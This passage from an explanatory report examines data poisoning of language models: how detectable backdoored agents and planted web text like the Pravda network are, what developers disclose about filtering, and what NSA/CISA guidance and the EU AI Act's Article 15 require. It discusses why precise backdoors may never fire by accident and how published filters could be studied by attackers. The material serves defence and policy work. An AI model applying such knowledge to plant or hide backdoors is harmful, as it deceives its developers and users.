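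A lack of reports is better evidence against attacks that many users would see, such as a persistent slant on a popular subject. It is also some evidence against imprecise backdoors, which sometimes activate without their trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran the unwanted command without a trigger in up to 0.06% of attempts. At that rate, an agent could run it up to 600 times in a million tasks, and somebody would probably notice. A more precise backdoor might never activate by accident.

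Planted text also takes time to reach a released model. Llama 3.1 came too early to have been trained on most of the Pravda network's pages, and DFRLab suggests that developers may only now be training capable open models on them. Text planted in 2026 may not affect a released model until 2027 or later.

### What developers disclose and outsiders can check

Developers acknowledge the risk in general terms. Anthropic writes that online content from anyone "might eventually end up in a model's training data", but its 2026 system card and training data summary don't specify what its cleaning classifiers look for, how much planted text they would miss, or which third parties supplied data.

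Companies that run commercial web crawlers, including AI companies, also don't publish what they fetch or store, so *Anti-AI in the Wild* relied on Common Crawl instead. Outsiders can search Common Crawl's index for a suspicious site and run the site's pages through published filters, as the study did, but this shows only what could have entered a company's corpus.

Testing for memorised text examines the model more directly, but it works best on a base model, which has not been through post-training. Training a chatbot for conversation hides much of what the underlying model would otherwise reproduce. Few developers release large base models, so DFRLab used one that it describes as roughly two generations behind the frontier. A failed test is also inconclusive, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

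When a developer publishes its training corpus, as the developers of Olmo 3 do, outsiders can search it for a known poisoning campaign, measure how many of the campaign's pages passed the filters and ask for their removal before the next training run. Publication also lets attackers study the filters, so companies have a security reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one.

A company could add 1,000 harmless test documents to its crawl, count how many reach the final corpus, and publish the count with a description of the documents. This would not disclose its filters, and it would give outsiders a measured inclusion probability for a commercial pipeline, which no public study provides.

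### What official guidance and law require

Governments now recognise data poisoning as a risk, but their main texts on it set no measurable level of protection. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, summarises research and does not recommend particular policies. The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary and has no pass-or-fail criteria for developers.

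In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists maliciously modified data as a main risk, alongside the data supply chain and gradual changes in data over time. The agencies recommend that organisations record where their data comes from, use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering, and store data on trusted systems.

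These measures do little against text that was malicious from the start. A developer could follow them closely and still train on a planted comment that was correctly recorded and never altered.

The EU's AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including data poisoning. The article also covers tampering with pretrained components, which matters to companies that build on another developer's model.

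Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but they don't have to state how many poisoned examples it can withstand or what share of planted text their filters catch. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. The article applies to high-risk systems, which may include general-purpose models as components, but not to every general-purpose model.

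The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

A regulator could set a minimum catch rate as a measurable standard, but the result would depend on the attacks in the test, and a developer could tune its filters to pass. A certified radius doesn't depend on the attack's design, but no developer can currently afford to compute a useful one for a whole frontier model. Requiring developers to publish the results of blind trials like TrojAI's would be more realistic.
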